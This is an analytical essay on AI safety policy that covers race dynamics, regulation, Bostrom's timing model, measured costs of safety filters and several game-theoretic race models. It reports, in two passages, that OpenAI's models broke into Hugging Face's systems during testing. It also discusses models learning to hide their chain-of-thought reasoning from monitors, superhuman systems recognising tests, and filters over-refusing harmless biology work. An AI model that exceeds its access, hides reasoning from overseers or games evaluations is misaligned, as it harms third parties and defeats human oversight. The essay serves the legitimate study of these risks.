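Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because companies have to build products around it and change how they work. They say this slow spread leaves time to find and fix problems.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that races to the bottom happen. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all once saved money on safety because other people bore the harm, and those races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. The paper notes that Waymo, a careful developer, is ahead in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. It therefore favours rules for each industry that uses AI over limits on the models.

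They also want to put the main defences where an attack would do its damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and browser warnings protect people better than a model's refusals. They would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons. Such defences work whichever AI system the attacker uses. If they were good enough, it would matter much less whether cheap unsafe systems displaced safe ones.

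Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could help settle the question. They expect dangerous systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone gives them important ones. For example, if a robot stole paper clips because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

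The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems is a problem for this view, because the models did harm during testing, before any customer had used them. OpenAI's response fits the view better: it paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. There is also less reason to expect gradual adoption inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting for other industries to adapt.

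*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against demanding too much proof before acting. In the 1960s and 1980s, calls for more evidence helped delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper recommends that regulation begin by making AI risks easier to identify and study. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather evidence, so the dispute is mainly about what to restrict in the meantime.

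Someone can reject their premise and still oppose a slowdown. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology may be exceptional even if its effects arrive gradually at first. But it concludes that slowing down would be a mistake, because defenders must keep up with adversaries who are improving their attacks.

### Losing ground to China

President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but said people were warning of "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on his own judgment.

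David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans get their driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval, while China would not adopt the same constraints.

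How much a testing queue would shrink the lead depends on whether a company can train its next model while it waits. Suppose testing delays each release by a month. If the company can train the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models shrinks by one month in total. If it can't start the next model until the tests are over, it loses another month with each generation, and an eight-month lead lasts for eight generations. A nine-month queue would immediately eliminate the whole lead that Sacks estimates.

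Amodei replies that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI companies, but they don't limit what the companies can build.

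Trump's argument is much stronger if the warnings are wrong. In the two-country race described earlier, neither country would gain from an agreement if rushing did no harm. If the danger is real, winning is worth less, because the winner may be unable to control what it has built.

### Incumbents and cartels

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on it. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect licences for powerful AI to concentrate the market.

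Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions protect small competitors but also let them offer AI without the required precautions. That is harmless only while the exempt models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which may not last because training keeps getting cheaper.

Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour laws, though he grants that big chains find it easier to comply. The AI industry would probably be more concentrated than the restaurant industry even without safety rules, because the most capable models need so much computing power.

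Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern. But a company can believe in a rule and still profit from it, so how the rule would affect competitors is a better test than whether the company is sincere.

Another objection to a joint slowdown is that companies could use it to charge customers more. In September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline both companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman agreed that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. But a company that delays for long on its own still risks losing customers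 to rivals.

Liability reaches every company that sells in a country, without any agreement between them. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's strict product liability rules cover standalone software, so injured people need not prove that the maker was careless. The threat is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a company of that size ran a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but its owners' expected loss would be less than $10 billion. Their incentive to prevent the disaster would therefore be less than a tenth of what it would be under full liability.

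Sacks may not see this as a serious gap. He has said that concern about AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

### Companies that write their own rules

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is causing a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry design the remedy. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts business first, since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. He says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way.

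Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that they work inside banks only because governments require it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from the industry's own funders, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. Amodei suggested the evaluation group METR, but a critic Karpf quotes says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

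This is a case for government rules rather than against restraint, and Amodei accepts part of it. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making such decisions. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one." In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that the US government should empower outside overseers of frontier developers. A law could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators, but it wouldn't close the pay gap. The government would still have to pay evaluators well or restrict their moves to companies they had inspected.

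### The power to stop everyone

An enforcer needs authority over everyone who could build or run unsafe AI to keep it out of use everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan examine the danger of such powers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and other developers can match frontier models within months. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict downloadable models and license new releases, and they might go on to control what researchers can publish.

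As AI methods become more efficient, these controls would extend to ever smaller computers. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, within about two and a half years a single chip could do the work of the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The draft's ban on research into more efficient methods might prevent this, but that ban is the kind of control over research that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

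Critics of coordinated restraint warn that a mistaken ban on AI could prevent benefits that nobody has yet foreseen, and they cite encryption as an example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, partly because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

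Concentrating AI in a few approved companies also creates single points of failure. If many services depend on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all. Computer worms exploited a similar weakness in the 2000s, when Microsoft Windows was widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. For example, hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems.

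Supporters of an agreement can reply that an unrestrained race may concentrate power even more, in the company or state that wins. They can also limit what the enforcer may do. The consensus rule in MIRI's draft makes its council harder to abuse, but also easier to block. Resilience depends on competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected it. They also concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

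### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but thinks long delays can do too much harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If it could prevent all those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 5 million more deaths, and each year about 62 million.

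In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives them 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

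The 97 per cent figure compares launching immediately with never launching. Waiting while researchers reduce the risk may be better than either. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. On that assumption, when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 18 per cent.

By this measure, the common rule in Gan's model would do much more good than harm. About a tenth of the population would die during the 51 extra months at Bostrom's rate, but catastrophe becomes so much less likely that the average person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits still rises from 25 to about 86 per cent. Bostrom's rate probably overstates the deaths during a short delay, because 170,000 deaths a day in a world of about 8 billion people amount to one person in 130 each year.

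Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Such a pause still requires a long lead over competitors or an agreement with them.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

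- It could come too early, which would make people less willing to pause when it mattered.
- Governments could exempt military projects, moving development out of public view.
- Chips and training methods could keep improving, so that AI advanced in a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended.
- A temporary ban could become permanent, or its enforcers could push society towards totalitarianism.

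Bostrom's calculations include only people alive today. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss and much longer delays can be justified. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the narrower view was correct, but thought it could form part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably measure the benefits lost to restrictions, although they oppose many of those restrictions.

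### What would settle the dispute

Values explain some of these disagreements, such as how much future generations count. But the choice between cheaper safety, common rules, a treaty, a lead and no coordinated restraint also depends on five factual questions:

- **How large is the cost of safety?** If it is small, careful developers can compete with little help. If it is very large, a short lead won't pay for it.
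- **Does competition make developers cut safety?** Waymo's success suggests that customers and regulators can reward care, whereas Karpf and Amodei see a race to the bottom.
- **Will states pay for a costlier safe option?** A treaty requires governments to accept a slower or more expensive technology while they fear their rivals.
- **Can anyone verify restraint?** If not, careful parties would be exposed to cheats. If checking requires intrusive surveillance, the objection from concentrated power becomes stronger.
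- **Have commitments held when they became costly?** Karpf expects companies to drop promises that get in their way, and the record of past promises can show how often they do.

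## How large the cost of safety is

A developer that takes safety precautions may end up with a model that is less capable, costs more to run or is released later. Researchers have measured the first two effects for current systems, but there are few figures on delays.

### Lost performance

In 2022, OpenAI used human ratings to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training text back in. Users had little reason to mind the remaining loss, because people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3.

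Later studies look at reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model refuses after a short, fixed passage of thinking, while in SafeChain it reasons at length before responding. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

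| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Or trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless, but also worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

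The result varied a lot between models. A DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain lost 1 point on the science test, about two questions out of 198, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model lost 8 points and became very slightly more harmful. The SafeChain paper had reported that the training could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses.

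They suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would write. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, and 21.2 per cent higher with another set of examples, while the safety gains remained. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from their own output. Much of the tax in the table may therefore come from crude training data, which developers can fix.

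It is less clear whether these methods can remove the loss entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods available by then reduced the loss but left a slight one. Newer methods aim to eliminate it. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, teaches the model to reason about safety, picks training examples of moderate difficulty and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

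Safety training sometimes raises test scores. Leike notes that several companies have seen this on some benchmarks, which makes the performance tax negative there.

All these studies measure how much ability a model loses when it learns to refuse bad requests. Some of those requests are trivial, such as one in Huang and colleagues' paper for a Spanish swear word. Teaching a model to refuse them is very different from ensuring that a very capable system doesn't pursue aims of its own. Huang and colleagues also add safety training as a separate last step, so their experiments may overstate the loss for developers who train for safety and reasoning together.

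### Running costs

Companies also put filters around their models. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are smaller AI systems that watch conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, tested in 2025, added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. (It amounts to about 19 of them.)

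*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then cut the cost. It compares four designs, including an updated implementation of the original.

| Design | Computing (original design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for the user's prompt and the model's answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
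| A cheap filter for everything, a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, then a better filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe adds almost no computing because it reuses calculations the model already makes. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more expensive filter. Attackers hired to test the four designs found serious weaknesses least often in the last one, so in this case the better protection cost less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 per cent for one of the company's large models. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, which takes less computing to run.

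That difference could decide the earlier price war, in which the unsafe provider had costs of 0.50 and charged 0.52. If computing were the only cost, the first filter would raise a safe provider's costs to about 0.62, so it would lose about 0.10 on every sale at 0.52. The newer filter would raise its costs to only 0.505, leaving a profit of 0.015 per sale.

But the average refusal rate is a poor measure of how refusals affect customers who work in sensitive fields. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. More than 95 per cent of early sessions never triggered this or any other fallback, yet biologists could hardly use the new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

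In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. For a drug company without special access, that is a performance loss of close to 100 per cent.

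Model prices don't reflect these costs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the guarded Fable and the less restricted Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply to use, are the same underlying model and have the same price per token. Anthropic absorbs the cost of the filters, but customers still have to deal with the refusals.

### Keeping reasoning readable

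Another precaution is to check a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it works, for signs of misbehavior. This works only if the text stays intelligible and reflects how the model reaches its answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks at length, get similar ability and see more of the reasoning. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a "monitorability tax". Its size depends on the pair of models. For example, if the smaller model needed a quarter of the computing for each token but wrote six times as many tokens, it would use 50 per cent more computing for the same task.

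Safety measures may also reduce a model's performance in ways that are hard to measure. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, because a model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good but conceals what matters. This restriction rules out training that might have made OpenAI's models better. To estimate the loss, the company would have to train a second model without the restriction.

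For now, keeping a model's reasoning readable doesn't seem to reduce its performance much. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's ability and how readable its reasoning is. In one small model, though, training on instruction-following made the reasoning very readable but performance substantially worse. And if a future model reasons better in a form that people can't follow, requiring readable reasoning could reduce performance much more than it does now.

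### Time before release

Leike says it took OpenAI about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned model fit for release. The company later got this down to three months by reusing data and code. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned before releasing it in March 2023. These periods overstate the delay due to safety, because the same work made the models more useful. But they leave out any safety work that developers did before or during the main training.

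Leike warns against assuming that the time will keep shrinking. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need AI systems to help evaluate them, and the methods for that are still under development.

The release of Fable 5 shows that a developer can partly choose whether a safety measure delays a model or reduces its performance. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter instead, so other users got the model sooner, but it performed worse for biologists. A comparison of release dates alone would have missed that loss of performance.

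### A premium measured in months

Expressing running costs and delays in months makes them easier to compare. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

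If safety multiplies the cost of a task by *k*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, progress makes up for the premium after

12 × ln *k* / ln *r* months.

If *r* is 13, a twofold premium equals 3.2 months of progress and a tenfold premium equals 10.8 months. The first filter's 23.7 per cent premium equals one month, and the newer filter's 1 per cent premium equals about a day and a half.

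The answer depends heavily on *r*. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score, but two years later they fall only 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues, who estimate a 24.5-fold fall for one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold fall for a harder set.

| Yearly fall in cost | 10 per cent premium | Twofold premium | Tenfold premium |
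|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 30 days | 7.1 months | 23.6 months |
| 4.7-fold | 22 days | 5.4 months | 17.9 months |
| 13-fold | 14 days | 3.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 24.5-fold | 11 days | 2.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 75-fold | 8 days | 1.9 months | 6.4 months |

Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Prices may also fall more slowly for long, open-ended jobs, where people have to check the work.

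A safe provider cannot eliminate a twofold premium by waiting three months, because its unsafe rival's costs fall too. Suppose a task costs the unsafe provider 1.00 and the safe one 2.00. After 3.2 months, the safe provider's cost is 1.00, but its rival's is 0.50. After a year, their costs are about 0.15 and 0.08. The safe provider still pays twice as much, so it would still lose a price war.

With the same budget per task, the safe provider can always offer what its rival offered 3.2 months ago. That lag may be tolerable if the safe provider already has a lead. By the same formula, an eight-month lead in cost would cover a premium of about 5.5 times. A tenfold premium would be much harder to tolerate, because it would put the safe provider almost 11 months behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's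 graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A safe provider that far behind would therefore be selling little that its customers couldn't run for themselves.

Falling costs help by shrinking the absolute gap, which in the example drops from 1.00 to 0.08 within a year. A hospital that would otherwise pay a person 50 for the same task may not care about 0.08. It can afford to choose the safe system, or a regulator can require it to, without much hardship. A company that buys billions of such tasks will still notice the difference. The ratio improves only if safety methods get cheaper faster than AI does, as Anthropic's filters did.

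### Small premiums or years of delay

Measurements so far are encouraging, given that Christiano thought society might bear even a twofold premium for safe AI. A modern misuse filter requires about 1 per cent more computing, and better data recovers much of the reasoning ability lost in safety training. Both penalties shrank quickly once researchers worked on them.

People who expect safe superhuman AI to need years of delay can accept all of these figures. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so there is no method whose cost could be estimated. No developer could bear the cost of such a delay alone. At Epoch's rate, falling even two years behind is like paying 169 times as much for the same work, and Scher and colleagues allow for decades of delay.

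The two expectations concern different things. Filters and refusals mostly protect against people who misuse a model, and they work while the model is weak enough for people to test it thoroughly. A superhuman system might recognise the tests, or do work that its overseers can't evaluate. The low cost of present precautions is therefore good evidence that companies can afford them, but weak evidence about what later ones will cost. The fact that costs have fallen as models have improved is somewhat reassuring, because a method that was about to stop working might be expected to get more expensive first, though this is a guess about how such methods fail.

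A better measurement would track how much extra computing and time a fixed standard of safety requires as models improve. A developer could finish one pretrained model in two ways, with every precaution and with none, and keep the second version locked away. Outside testers would give both versions the same long, realistic jobs and measure how much more computing and time the first needed to do them equally well. Fable and Mythos are close to such a pair, but they differ only in their filters, so comparing them would not show the effect of alignment training. If the difference shrank over several generations of models, Christiano's hope would look much more realistic. If it grew, developers would have an early warning that they needed more time or more coordination.

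That still assumes the testers can tell whether the careful version is safe. To check this, researchers could train a hidden aim into a model and ask a separate team, who don't know what it is, to find and remove it. The hours and computing power the team needs would directly measure the cost that the existing figures omit. The most important results would be how fast that effort grows as models get stronger, and whether the team starts to declare models safe when the hidden aim is still there.

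## Whether competition makes developers cut safety

A company that can afford a precaution may still skip it to stay ahead of a rival. Outsiders rarely learn which safety work a company skipped, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. In all of these models, competition can make developers careless, but the models differ on when it does so and on whether rivals are more careful when they know more about each other.

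### Why close races are dangerous

The analysis of the windfall clause extends a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In both, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level *s* is the chance that it then avoids disaster. A leader known to be ahead by *Δ* chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it.

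If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers it to 60 per cent. The more capable team wins either way, and it takes risks only to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake.

Extra teams make a close race more likely. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*, so with *n* teams the top team's average lead over the second is *μ*/(*n* + 1). That lead is half as large with five teams as with two. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, which makes the range of capability twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

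| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose its safety level for an average race. If it lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is 1 for the two teams in the table. If these teams then learn that they are close, they cut their precautions. If they learn that they are far apart, they can't become any safer, because they were already taking every precaution. Information can therefore only increase the risk for these two teams.

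Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions in which more information or more teams lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if every team's capability is known to all. More teams can reduce the risk slightly when capability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

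### When a rule against haste helps

Teams in that model choose once and can't learn from experience. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which players copy whichever behaviour earns the most. A safe player takes precautions, which reduce its earnings, and advances one step a round. An unsafe player skips them and advances *s* steps, where *s* is now a speed greater than 1, but it has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Players share a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Some players start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

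If the prize is large and close, the costs and benefits of each round hardly matter. Two unsafe players reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both therefore do better if both are safe when

*s*(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour spreads only above a higher threshold, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe player also takes the whole prize from a safe one. If unsafe players are 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

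| Chance of a setback | Better for the players as a group | What most players do | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Haste | Haste | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Haste | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little or none |

As the number of players increases, the range in which they choose safety on their own disappears, and a rule helps over a wider range. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe player, who then wins.

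The results change if the prize is far off and players earn most of their money along the way. In one example, each round is worth 4 to the two players together, and precautions cost each safe player 1. Two safe players then earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, reduced by the chance of a setback, so both do better without precautions if that chance is below 50 per cent and no inspector catches them. But players who copy each other's safe moves may stay careful even when the chance is lower. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

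This conclusion doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the players earn. They get similar results when a setback hurts every player, but they don't count harm to bystanders. Two companies might both gain from a race with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, but nobody else would accept those odds if the disaster could kill them.

### When safety gets harder as AI improves

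In both models, precautions slow a developer down by an amount that never changes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost of safety depend on how capable the system is. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

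Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, and *θ* determines how much harder safety is to achieve as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies those odds by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and the developer starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of computing raises that chance to 91 per cent if *θ* is 0.5, but lowers it to 86 per cent if *θ* is 2.

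When the competitors are identical, more expensive computing therefore makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example. The steady fall in the price of computing makes the race more dangerous when *θ* is above that threshold, even if developers divide their budgets as before, and safer when *θ* is below it. This is a second reason to care whether Christiano is right that the cost of safety will shrink as a share of the total.

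The model also helps to assess whether governments should subsidise careful developers. A subsidy large enough to put one developer so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up makes a safe outcome almost certain, because that developer no longer has to hurry and can spend cheap computing on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire, because if a government helps the more careful of two developers, the other may cut safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to compensate. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer reliably works best only if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless.

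This complicates the strategy of holding a lead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the researchers, warns that a small lead can be especially dangerous, because the developer who is behind may still catch up by trading safety for performance. It suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than unconditional discounts. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a computer for many combinations of inputs but could not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

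### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but doubted anyone could enforce a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what would stop two such companies from slowing down.

In their model, the risk of disaster rises as the more advanced company pushes ahead. A company that stops developing can still sell what it has. If its rival stopped, a company would gain by continuing as long as development raised its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it added. For example, it would continue if another month raised profits by 3 per cent and carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster. Once the risk passed 3 per cent, each company would want to stop if the other did.

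If each company can immediately see the other stop, the race ends by that point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, the companies may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each puts too little trust in the other's rationality. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also lets a company wait for its rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can prevent an early stop that slower news would have allowed.

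The companies in *Racing to Ruin* can't start again once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let them slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI, and disaster is possible only when AI gets ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. Whether the companies keep pace with safety research depends on the hazard they would face by racing:

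- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would rather pace together than race. But in one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races on, so the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does better by pacing only if the other paces too. If safety research ran at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and both companies would prefer to pace at a much smaller hazard.

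Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months while its rival keeps to the speed of safety research, which is half of full speed. By racing in secret, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. In the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers above, that period can be about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

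The model may understate the case for such reports, because it assumes that a hidden AI system does no harm until release. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

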